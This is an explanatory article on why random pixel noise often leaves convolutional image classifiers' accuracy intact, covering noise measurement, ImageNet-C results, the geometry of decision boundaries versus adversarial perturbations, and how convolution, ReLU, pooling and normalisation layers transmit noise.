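# Why random noise often fails to lower the accuracy of convolutional image classifiers

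## Noise, accuracy and how the two are measured

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that classifies an image by passing its pixel values through many layers of small, repeated calculations. Images are often noisy because dim light, the camera's sensor and transmission errors randomly raise or lower pixel values. Moderate random noise often has little effect on the network's accuracy, but strong noise, or a kind of noise absent from the training images, can lower it to the level of random guessing.

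That description contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that random noise of moderate strength often does little harm. The second is that the harm depends on which noise the network was trained on. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports a stark example of this dependence. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white dots) did no better than chance on uniform noise (a fine, even grain), though a network of the same design trained on uniform noise outperformed human observers on it.

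Neither claim means these networks are immune to noise. Strong noise lowers accuracy, often badly, and on some tasks fairly weak noise does too. The question is why random noise is such an unreliable way to make a classifier err.

### What the network computes

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and each value runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (the most the format allows).

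The first layer slides a set of filters, which are small tables of weights, across this grid. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by its weights and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right therefore gives a large output at a vertical edge and an output close to zero on a blank wall. ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network often used in noise research, starts with 64 filters of 7×7 pixels.

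Later layers apply new filters to the outputs of earlier ones, with a few other operations in between. Normalisation subtracts a mean from each filter's outputs and divides by a standard deviation; ResNet-50 takes both from running averages stored during training. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Pooling, which only some layers use, shrinks the grid by replacing each small window with its average or maximum. The values that inner layers pass on are called intermediate features. The last layer takes weighted sums of the final features to produce one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

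Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many passes through a set of labelled photographs so that the correct class scores higher. The usual set is ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 images for testing (*SoTTA*, 2023). The training photographs contain almost no noise (Rodner, Simon and colleagues, *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, 2016). Standard recipes crop and mirror them but add no noise, so a standard ResNet-50 isn't exposed to heavy noise until it is tested. It classifies 76.1% of clean test images correctly (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, 2020).

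### What the noise looks like

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. About one in twenty of these numbers is larger than 2σ in magnitude. The result looks like the coloured grain of a photograph taken in poor light. Uniform noise adds numbers drawn evenly from the interval between −w and w, so no pixel value changes by more than w. Its standard deviation is w/√3, and at equal standard deviation the two kinds of noise look much alike.

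Salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of pixels fully black or fully white and leaves the rest unchanged. Bit errors can cause it. Studies differ widely in the share of pixels they alter. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) uses five levels from 1% to 22%, whereas Geirhos and colleagues went up to 95%.

In all of these kinds of noise, the change at one pixel is independent of the changes at its neighbours. In structured noise, nearby values rise and fall together, which produces patches, stripes or a texture across the picture. Careless comparisons can mislead, since patchy noise might do more damage because it is patchy or only because there is more of it. *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* (2026), a paper on noise injected inside networks, avoids this problem by giving its different noises the same energy (the same average sum of squares), so that only the structure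 differs.

### From σ to length

Researchers measure the size of noise in two ways. One is σ, the typical change to a single pixel value. The other is the length of the change to the whole image, treated as a vector with one component per pixel value. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

For Gaussian noise the conversion is short. Call the changes δ₁, …, δₙ. Each δᵢ² averages σ², so the sum of all n of them averages nσ², and

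‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) ≈ σ√n.

The length of the noise is close to σ√n, and it varies from one draw to the next by only about σ/√2, however large n is. A 224×224 colour image has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. Noise with σ = 0.10 has a length of about 39, give or take 0.07.

That is also roughly where a standard ResNet-50 fails on half of its test images. Rusak and colleagues drew a random Gaussian direction for each image and moved along it, away from the clean picture, until the network gave a wrong answer. The median length at which this happened was 39.0. With uniform noise it was 39.1. Dividing 39.0 by 388 gives σ ≈ 0.10, a grain that anyone can see but that does not hide the object. (A perturbation computed to fool the network can be far shorter.)

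The true σ is slightly more than 0.10 because of clipping. The software cuts off any value that noise would push below 0 or above 1, so the change that reaches the network is smaller than the one drawn. This hardly matters for weak noise but matters a lot for strong noise. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives a length of 194, while Rusak and colleagues put the actual average at 135.

Length is useful for comparing Gaussian noise with noise that has no σ. Turning a mid-grey value of 0.5 black or white changes it by 0.5, so altering a share p of all n values this way gives a length of about 0.5√(pn). Rodner and colleagues trained networks to tell 200 species of birds apart and then blacked out 4% of the pixel values, which the eye hardly notices. They were surprised that accuracy fell by 20 percentage points for two older networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and by 10 for a third, VGG19. But for a mid-grey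 image, this change has a length of about 39, the same as Gaussian noise at σ = 0.10, so the noise was not especially mild by this measure.

In the same study, random changes to brightness with a standard deviation of 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.06 of that range, cut AlexNet's accuracy on a set of flower species from 87.0% to 43.6%. Moderate noise does little harm for many networks and tasks, but there are exceptions. Tasks that require fine distinctions between similar species seem likely to be among them.

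The claim looks stronger on ordinary ImageNet classes. *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (2022) reports that ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, had a clean accuracy of 78.3% and lost 2 points at a Gaussian noise strength of 0.05, 31 points at 0.3 and 45 points at 0.4. The paper labels these strengths as variances, in units of 255. Taken literally, the 0.3 setting would mean a σ of only 0.034, far too faint to cause a 31-point loss, so the strengths are more likely standard deviations. Even then, the losses are smaller than those Rusak and colleagues measured for the same design, so the shape of the curve (flat at first, then steep) is more reliable than its exact position.

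### The ImageNet-C test set

Many published figures for accuracy under noise come from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, producing 3.75 million corrupted images. Three are types of noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (which arises because light comes in discrete particles) and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. The others are four blurs, four weather effects such as fog and snow, and four digital distortions such as pixelation.

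For Gaussian noise the five severities are these, with the length that σ√n gives before clipping:

| Severity | σ | σ√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 31 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 47 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 70 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 101 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 147 |

ResNet-50's median of 39.0 falls between the two mildest levels. The formula again overestimates the length at severity 5, the top of the scale, for which *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) gives a mean of 99.3. The images are also lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise has slight compression damage too.

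Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, because a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. They allow training on other distortions, including uniform noise, and supply four extra corruptions for tuning. If a network is trained on Gaussian noise, its full ImageNet-C score partly reflects its accuracy on the same kind of noise. Rusak and colleagues put such scores in brackets and give a separate figure that excludes the three noise corruptions.

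The simplest score is accuracy averaged over the five severities. By that measure, a standard ResNet-50 gets 29.3% on Gaussian noise and 39.2% over all 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich prefer a ratio, the corruption error, which divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet so that hard and easy corruptions count alike:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet),

where Eₛ is the share of images that the network gets wrong at severity s. The mean over all 15 corruptions is the "mCE". ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80% on Gaussian noise. AlexNet errs on 88.6% of those images on average, so ResNet-50 errs on about 71%, which agrees with the 29.3% accuracy above.

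A variant subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing, so it compares how much accuracy each one loses. ResNet-50 then scores 104% for Gaussian noise, which means it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet. It classifies more of the noisy images correctly only because its accuracy on clean images is much higher.

Averaging over severities hides how steeply error rises with severity. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) lists an error of 97.8% for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise. Such work usually uses only severity 5, which would explain why the error is so much higher than 71%. The corresponding accuracy of 2.2% is close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Severity levels are also hard to compare across corruptions. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*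 adds six new corruptions to four from ImageNet-C, and even after recalibration the new ones were often harsher than the originals at level 5.

A model's accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to its accuracy under noise. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained vision models on images with strong Gaussian noise (σ between 0.20 and 0.44). Two vision transformers, which split an image into patches, had clean accuracies of 78.4% and 78.8% but scored 30.5% and about 60% under noise.

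Some of the accuracy lost on ImageNet-C is due to the means and variances that a network's normalisation layers stored during training on clean images. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) recomputed these statistics for ResNet-50 from the corrupted images, and average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. This is modest support for the claim about training, because the network already had filters that could classify many of the corrupted images, but its stored statistics were wrong for them.

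### Average accuracy and the single image

Accuracy is an average over images, so it can stay the same while individual answers change. Rodner and colleagues show this without adding noise. When they mirrored their bird photographs, AlexNet's answer changed on 14% of the images, but its accuracy stayed at 62.56% because new errors and new correct answers cancelled out.

To measure the effect of noise separately from accuracy, we can compare the network's answer on the noisy image with its answer on the clean one, whether or not either is right. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the probability that the answer changes the flip probability. For noise δ, it is the probability that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where f(x) is the class that the network picks for image x. They measure it on ImageNet-P, a companion test set to ImageNet-C with much fainter changes. Faint Gaussian noise flipped AlexNet's answer 23.65%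 of the time. ResNet-50's rate was 59% of that, or about one image in seven. These rates are averages, so a network with a low rate may still change its answer easily on a particular image.

An image's sensitivity to noise is partly predictable. Rodner and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.004 on a 0-to-1 scale, and measured how much the network's top score changed. It changed most for low-contrast objects and hardly at all for birds with distinctive colour patterns. The network had classified the sensitive images with high confidence before the noise was added, so high confidence on a clean image did not guarantee a stable score.

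## Why a random change rarely crosses the decision boundary

A classifier can be both fragile and tolerant of noise. A very small change to an image may cause an error, while nearly all random changes, even much larger ones, leave the answer the same. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the subject, distinguishes these two properties. Most robustness research examines whether any change within a given distance of the image causes an error, whereas noise tolerance depends on what proportion of those changes do. The two properties are related through the shape of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's answer switches from one class to another.

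### A flat boundary

The simplest case is a classifier with two classes and a flat boundary. It multiplies each of the image's d pixel values by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant: f(x) = w·x + b. A positive result means one class and a negative result the other. (This d is the same number as the n in σ√n.)

Adding a change δ to the image changes the result by w·δ. A change at right angles to w has no effect, however long it is. The shortest way to the boundary runs straight along w, and its length is

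r = |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

This is the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Now suppose we move in a random direction v of length 1 instead, and write u = w/‖w‖ for the direction that matters. A step of length t along v brings the image closer to the boundary by only t(u·v), so it reaches the boundary when

t = r / |u·v|,

stepping backwards if v happens to point away.

If we rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one, u·v is the first coordinate of v. Because v has length 1, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. Since v is equally likely to point in any direction, each square averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. That makes t about √d · r. For a 224×224 RGB image, √d is about 388, so a typical random step has to be hundreds of times longer than the shortest step that reaches the boundary.

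The crossing distance varies widely between random directions. Half of all random directions have a component along u smaller than 0.67/√d, so the median crossing distance is roughly 1.5√d · r. A few directions are so nearly parallel to the boundary that they cross it only very far out.

Gaussian noise behaves in the same way. Its component along u is a random number with standard deviation σ, whatever the size of the image. The other d − 1 components make up almost all of the length σ√d, but they run parallel to a flat boundary. Noise with σ = 0.10 and a length of 39 therefore moves an image towards or away from that boundary by only about 0.1.

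### Between random and worst-case noise

Real networks have many classes and curved boundaries. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how far the result holds for such networks, and also studied the cases between random noise and adversarial attack. They choose m random directions and search for the shortest combination of them that changes the classifier's answer. With m = 1, this is random noise. With m = d, the search covers the whole space and finds the smallest adversarial perturbation. They call everything in between semi-random noise, in which the directions are random and an adversary chooses how to combine them.

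If the decision boundary is flat, the shortest change that reaches it using only m random directions in a d-dimensional input space has length about √(d/m) · r, where r is the shortest distance to the boundary in any direction. Only the part of the boundary's normal vector w that lies within the chosen directions helps the change reach the boundary. On average, this part has m/d of the squared length of w, so its length is about √(m/d) times that of w, and the distance to the boundary grows by a factor of about √(d/m).

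Because of the square root, searching even a small fraction of the dimensions helps an adversary a lot. If m is 1% of d, which is about 1,500 random directions for a 224×224 image, the factor is √100 = 10. The adversary can then find an error at ten times the smallest distance, and a change of that length may still be too faint to see.

The theorem's bounds are tight when m is large. At the confidence setting that Fawzi and colleagues plot, the squared factor stays between 0.8 and 1.3 times d/m once m reaches 250. For a single random direction, the same formulas place the distance to the boundary anywhere from 0.3 to 33 times √d · r, because one direction can easily point toward the boundary or run nearly parallel to it.

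The √(d/m) rule needs an extra condition when boundaries are curved. Each point on the boundary between two classes has a largest ball that touches it and stays on one side. The curvature κ is 1/R, where R is the smallest radius among these balls. If κr is below about 0.2m/d for every class near enough to matter, the rule still holds, with slightly wider limits. The threshold is stricter when m is small. Corners where three classes meet don't break the rule, because the condition applies to each pair of classes separately.

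A rough calculation shows where the condition comes from. Over a sideways distance s, a surface of radius R bends away from a flat plane by about s²/2R. Random noise that reaches the boundary has moved about √d · r sideways, and over that distance the boundary bends by about dr²/2R. This is small compared with r only if R is much greater than dr/2, or about 75,000r for a 224×224 picture, which is a strict requirement for a neural network's boundary.

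Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on trained networks. They measured the shortest successful perturbation within m random directions and divided it by √(d/m) · r, so that 1 means perfect agreement. These are averages over 1,000 images, where MNIST is a set of small handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes:

| Network and data | m = d/4 | d/16 | d/36 | d/64 | d/100 |
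|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The agreement is very close, but even in the last column, the search can use about 1,500 directions on ImageNet. Ordinary noise follows only one random direction, and the column doesn't test that case. The paper's evidence for it is mostly visual. In two-dimensional slices along random directions, the boundaries of three networks looked nearly flat away from the corners. The curvature in one of these slices was low enough to meet the condition at m = 0.001d, but for a single direction on ImageNet, the boundary would have to be about 150 times flatter still.

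In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) tested their formula for how much random noise a classifier tolerates. Using 200 ImageNet images and noises ranging from sparse (a few large changes) to uniform, they measured how large the noise had to be before 1.5% of random draws changed VGG-19's answer. The formula predicted this size closely for every noise they tried, even though they had fitted its one free constant, 0.72, on a linear classifier of handwritten digits.

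It also predicted the effect of rounding, which acts much like uniform noise. When Franceschi and colleagues reduced images to 3 bits, or eight levels, most kept their label although they were visibly degraded.

### From an error rate to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reverse this geometric reasoning in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, using a classifier's error rate under noise to calculate how close the nearest error should be.

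For a flat boundary at distance r, the noisy image is an error whenever the component of the noise along u exceeds r. That component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number falls below z. Solving for r gives

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so typical noise of this strength has a length of 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54, which is 24 times the distance to the nearest error. In three dimensions, the noise would have a length of only 0.17, less than that distance.

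We can picture the noisy copies of an image as points on a sphere around it, and the decision boundary as a plane that slices off a cap. The error rate is the cap's share of the surface. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so the plane has to pass very near the clean image at the centre to cut off even 1%.

All this assumes a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related bound without that assumption. Its best-known predecessor is the result that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with the same area. A circle also gains the least area when a thin strip is added all the way round. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that noise lands in a region. Among all regions with the same probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a plane) gains the least probability when widened by a fixed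 margin. Scattered patches or thin strands of error would gain more, so more noisy images would fall within that margin of an error.

If any classifier errs on a share μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound applies only to the noisy copies, and the clean image could in principle lie further from the errors. To keep the nearest errors more than 5 away from typical noisy images, a network would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ on those images, even at σ = 0.6.

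### How closely networks follow the half-space picture

Ford and colleagues compared the flat-boundary formula with several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. A CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted. The networks also came close to the isoperimetric limit when Ford and colleagues measured distances from noisy images.

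The formula is less accurate for individual images. An ImageNet network classified a picture of a panda as "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws when noise with σ = 0.08 was added. From that rate, the formula predicts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as a kind of lemur. If the boundary at that distance were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would be misclassified, so the boundary is probably curved or surrounds a small pocket of errors.

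For a CIFAR-10 image, the paper gives a predicted distance to the decision boundary of 0.081 and a measured distance of 0.159. However, its stated error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 leads to a prediction of 0.115. The printed prediction would fit an error rate of 2.1%, so the paper may have misplaced a decimal point. Both predictions have the right scale but are smaller than the measured distance.

An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception to the pattern. It resisted small perturbations but was less accurate than an ordinary network on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 (78.2% against 96.9%). It appears to have learned to start by turning each pixel black or white at a threshold, which is a highly nonlinear operation.

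Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise on synthetic images, where they could compute the correct label exactly. Their network had to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. Adversarial perturbations of length 0.15 cut its accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%, and Gaussian noise of the same length was much less effective. Kindermans and Staats think the isoperimetric inequality explains part of the difference.

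They then trained the network on noise with σ = 0.08, which has a length of 4.8 on their 60×60 images, and accuracy under the same attack rose to 92.84%. This roughly matches the formula, which puts a flat boundary with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.08 at a distance of 0.19, slightly more than the attack's length of 0.15. The protection was weaker at 120×120 pixels, where an attack with the same change per pixel, and so twice the length, lowered accuracy to 88.52%.

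A single plane also can't account for strong noise, so the half-space model describes only mild noise and rare errors. Half of all noise draws push the image away from the plane, so the error rate can never exceed 50%. ResNet-50's error rate of 97.8% on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise must therefore involve many boundaries or curved ones.

### Newer measurements of the boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary more directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly. In an ordinarily trained network, a change of length 0.25 reduced accuracy to 1.9% along the first direction and to 10.5% along the tenth. Random mixtures of the 50 directions mostly met the boundary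 nearby as well, so the errors are not confined to isolated directions.

A single flat boundary could not produce this result, because after the search had covered the direction u, no step at right angles to u would reach the boundary. The image must have several boundaries around it, or one that curves around it.

When there are many boundaries, the distance to the nearest error does not determine how often noise causes one. If a single flat boundary lies 0.25 away, noise with σ = 0.1 crosses it in 0.6% of draws. With fifty such boundaries at right angles to one another, the noise crosses at least one in 27% of draws, although the nearest error is no closer. Assuming a single boundary matters less when estimating distance from the error rate. If fifty boundaries together cause an error rate of 1%, the formula for one plane underestimates their distance by a factor of only about 1.5, which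 may be why the formula did so well in the tests by Ford and colleagues.

Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature, using versions of the networks with smooth activation functions. They argue that earlier formulas for curvature, including those from Fawzi's group, were inaccurate. The √(d/m) theorem doesn't depend on those formulas, because it is based on the fitted balls. Curvature was notably smaller in random subspaces than in adversarial ones. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others.

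These measurements support the √d argument. A random direction mixes all these bends, and those of opposite sign partly cancel. A boundary can therefore be nearly flat along random directions even if it badly fails the ball condition, which depends on the sharpest bend anywhere. The weak point of the 2016 theory was that it required a very flat boundary, and these measurements suggest that a less strict condition is enough for random noise.

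Researchers also disagree about why errors lie so close to images. Several theories rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the probability lies close to any region that holds half of it. If the images of each class were spread smoothly through the space of possible pictures, nearly all of them would lie near an error. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shrinking the same photographs to several sizes. Adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of pixels rose, but real classes occupied an ever smaller share of the space, which violates the assumption behind most of these theories.

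They leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible. Their objection doesn't apply to the bound that Ford and colleagues use, because the only distribution in that bound is that of the noise, which is Gaussian by construction. Training data can't be the whole explanation, because *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses isoperimetric inequalities to show that networks with random weights also have adversarial examples.

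Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a different account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimate that, for CIFAR-10, the region of images a network confidently assigns to one class extends into about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural photographs of a class vary along only about 20. Because these regions extend into so many dimensions, any image is close to every class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust to adversarial attack.

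This doesn't necessarily make random noise more likely to cause errors. A half-space extends into all 3,072 dimensions and can still contain only 0.1% of the noisy copies of an image. The number of dimensions helps to explain why a short path to an error exists, but it is little help in estimating how often a random path leads to one. Salvatore and colleagues also begin each search from an image of pure noise, so their count may be more accurate near noise images than near photographs.

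### What σ and length leave undecided

Fawzi and colleagues are too generous in calling the √d factor a "blessing of dimensionality". In the flat case, the error rate at noise strength σ is Φ(−r/σ), which doesn't include the number of pixels. The √d factor is a ratio between two distances, so it can be large either because the network tolerates a lot of noise or because the nearest error is extremely close.

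Larger images don't seem to make models more tolerant of noise in practice. Kim and colleagues found that vision models that take 224×224-pixel inputs withstand Gaussian noise better than models that take 384×384. This may be surprising, since a network with more pixels per object could average neighbouring pixels and cancel some of the noise.

To predict the σ at which a network fails, we would need to know r for that network and how many boundaries surround each image, and neither can be derived from the dimension. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance to the boundary far more than the architecture or the accuracy on test images did, so r depends largely on how the network was trained.

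The basic argument is also silent on why two noises of equal length can do different amounts of damage. It treats all directions alike, and structured noise does not. Franceschi and colleagues extended the formula to Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ, a table of how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. If the total variance is 1, the factor √d becomes

‖w‖ / ‖√Σ w‖.

The denominator measures how much of the noise falls along w, the direction that the classifier uses. Suppose all the noise's energy is spread evenly over 1% of the dimensions. The noise is then ten times as effective as Gaussian noise of the same length if w lies entirely within those dimensions, and has no effect if w lies entirely outside them. If w is unrelated to those dimensions, the factor is √d, as it is for Gaussian noise. For a curved boundary, the direction perpendicular to the boundary at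 its nearest point replaces w.

Franceschi and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 30,000 ImageNet images with noise that fell only on nearly white pixels. If the directions the network is sensitive to were unrelated to whiteness, the noise needed for a 15% error rate would be between ½√d and 2√d times as long as the smallest distance to the decision boundary. Most images fell within this range, but those with many white pixels often needed more noise than the upper limit. The researchers say the likely reason is that white pixels tend to belong to the background, so the noise was no longer random with respect to what the network had learned to use.

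## What the layers do to noise added to the input or to intermediate features

The geometric argument treats a network as one function with a decision boundary in its input space. Noise passes through many layers, and each can weaken it, strengthen it or change its structure. Whether the predicted class changes depends largely on the size of the noise at a given layer relative to the signal, meaning the values that layer would compute for the clean image.

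### Noise through one filter

Suppose a filter has weights w₁, …, wₖ, and noise changes the values in its window by δ₁, …, δₖ. The output then changes by w₁δ₁ + … + wₖδₖ. If the δᵢ are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the variances of the terms add, so the change in the output has variance σ²(w₁² + … + wₖ²) and standard deviation σ‖w‖.

A filter that averages a 3×3 window has nine weights of 1/9. Its weight vector has length √(9/81) = 1/3, so the filter reduces the noise to σ/3. A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour has weights of 1 and −1. Its weight vector has length √2, so the filter raises the noise to 1.41σ. Edge detectors compute such differences, so noise in an image of a blank wall produces faint edges everywhere.

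The result is reversed if the noise is equal across the window. The output then changes by δ(w₁ + … + wₖ). The weights of the average sum to 1, so the noise passes through undiminished, whereas those of the difference sum to 0, so it disappears. Most structured noise lies between these extremes. If every pair of values in the window has correlation ρ, the noise leaves the filter with variance

σ²[(1 − ρ)‖w‖² + ρ(w₁ + … + wₖ)²].

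| Filter | Independent noise (ρ = 0) | Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | Equal across the window (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 average | 0.33σ | 0.75σ | σ |
| Two-pixel difference | 1.41σ | σ | 0 |

At equal strength per pixel, patchy noise changes the output of filters that sum over their window more than independent noise does, and it changes the output of filters that compare parts of their window less.

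Averaging blurs the image as well as weakening the noise, so its benefit depends on the ratio of signal to noise. Suppose the window contains exactly the pattern that the filter detects, so that the pixel values x are proportional to the weights w. The output signal is ‖x‖‖w‖ and the noise is σ‖w‖, so their ratio is ‖x‖/σ. A single pixel value in the window typically has a ratio of only ‖x‖/(σ√k), where k is the number of weights, so a perfect match improves the ratio by a factor of √k. ResNet-50's first filters have 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, for which the factor is about 12. A poor match gains less, and a pattern at right angles to the weights produces no signal.

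The simple rule σ‖w‖ applies only to the first layer, because neighbouring windows overlap. Two adjacent 3×3 windows share six of their nine pixels, so their outputs contain much of the same noise, and even pure Gaussian pixel noise is structured from the second layer on. Two successive 3×3 averages, for example, amount to one 5×5 filter with larger weights in the middle. Its length is 0.23, so 0.23σ remains, rather than the 0.11σ given by multiplying 1/3 by 1/3.

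### ReLU, pooling and normalisation

The effect of ReLU on noise depends on the clean input value. If that value is far below zero, the output is zero with or without noise. If it is far above zero, the noise passes unchanged. Near zero, only the positive half of the noise passes. For a clean value of exactly zero, the output has a mean of 0.40σ and a standard deviation of 0.58σ.

The ReLU gives zero-mean noise a positive mean, which is a problem for later layers. On a blank wall, every edge filter that should output zero instead outputs, on average, about 0.40 times its noise level, and averaging over the wall does not remove this offset.

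Average pooling over a 2×2 window halves the standard deviation of independent noise, and max pooling reduces it less. If the four clean values are equal and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the maximum has a standard deviation of 0.70σ and a mean 1.03σ above the clean value. If one clean value is much larger than the others, max pooling passes on that value with all its noise.

Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks*, compared mean and max pooling in small networks that classify handwritten digits, each with one convolutional layer of five 3×3 filters. They added noise to that layer's outputs after training and measured the variance of the ten class scores, but not the accuracy. Mean pooling greatly reduced independent noise. Max pooling also reduced additive noise, but it did badly when the noise was proportional to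 each feature's value, because it selects large values. Neither directly reduced noise that was the same across all features.

The same paper compares two networks without pooling, which had test accuracies of 92.32% and 92.11%. Each class score is a weighted sum of 3,380 features. Independent noise in the features adds variance to the score in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which for the digit 1 was 6,126 in one network and 6,283 in the other. Noise shared by all the features adds variance in proportion to the square of the summed weights, which was 434,192 in one network and 791 in the other, a ratio of about 550. Training on clean images evidently did little to constrain the sum of the weights.

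Normalisation with stored statistics scales signal and noise by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratio. But the stored statistics come from clean images, which is presumably why recomputing them helped ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. If the noise in a feature has as much variance as the signal, the feature's standard deviation is √2 times the stored value, and an earlier ReLU may also have shifted its mean. The next layer then receives values outside the range it received in training.

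### Why a trained layer can favour the signal

A whole layer contains many filters, and the noise reaches all of them. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, worked out when a layer passes on the signal better than the noise. They wanted to explain why large networks do well on new images, and for that they needed a measure of how much an error in one layer matters to the next ones. Their noise sensitivity of a layer, or a stack of layers, M at an input x is the average of

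‖M(x + η‖x‖) − M(x)‖² / ‖M(x)‖²,

where η is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1. It is the squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the clean output.

If M is simply a matrix of weights, we can calculate the average exactly. The error is ‖x‖Mη. Each row of M is a filter, and the noise leaving it has a variance equal to the row's squared length. Adding up the rows gives the sum of all the squared weights, written ‖M‖²_F. Proposition 3.1 in the paper therefore states that

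noise sensitivity = ‖M‖²_F ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖² ≥ ‖M‖²_F / ‖M‖₂².

Here ‖M‖₂ is the largest factor by which M can lengthen any vector, so ‖Mx‖ is at most ‖M‖₂‖x‖, and the inequality follows. The right-hand side, called the stable rank, is roughly the number of directions that the layer transmits strongly. It is 1 if a single direction dominates and equals the number of directions if the layer stretches them all equally.

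The noise in this definition is enormous. For a layer with h inputs, η has a length of about √h, so the noise is √h times as long as the signal. To find out what happens to weaker noise, we divide the sensitivity by h. Noise whose length is a share ε of the signal's length produces a relative error at the output of

ε√(sensitivity / h).

If a layer has 1,000 inputs and a stable rank of 10, and the signal lies along the direction the layer stretches most, the sensitivity is 10. Noise of 10% then becomes 0.1 × √(10/1000) = 0.01, or 1%. The noise shrinks relative to the signal because it is spread over 1,000 directions, of which the layer transmits only about ten strongly, while all the signal lies in the strongest one.

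The result depends heavily on how closely the signal aligns with the direction the layer lengthens most. If the layer lengthens the signal by only half the maximum factor, the relative noise at the output is 2%. If the signal points in a random direction, the layer lengthens it about as much as the noise, and relative noise of 10% stays at about 10%. Width alone is not enough either. A 1,000×1,000 matrix of independent random weights has a stable rank of about 250, so it only halves the relative noise even when the signal lies in the best direction. To do better, a layer needs suitable weights, which it gets from training.

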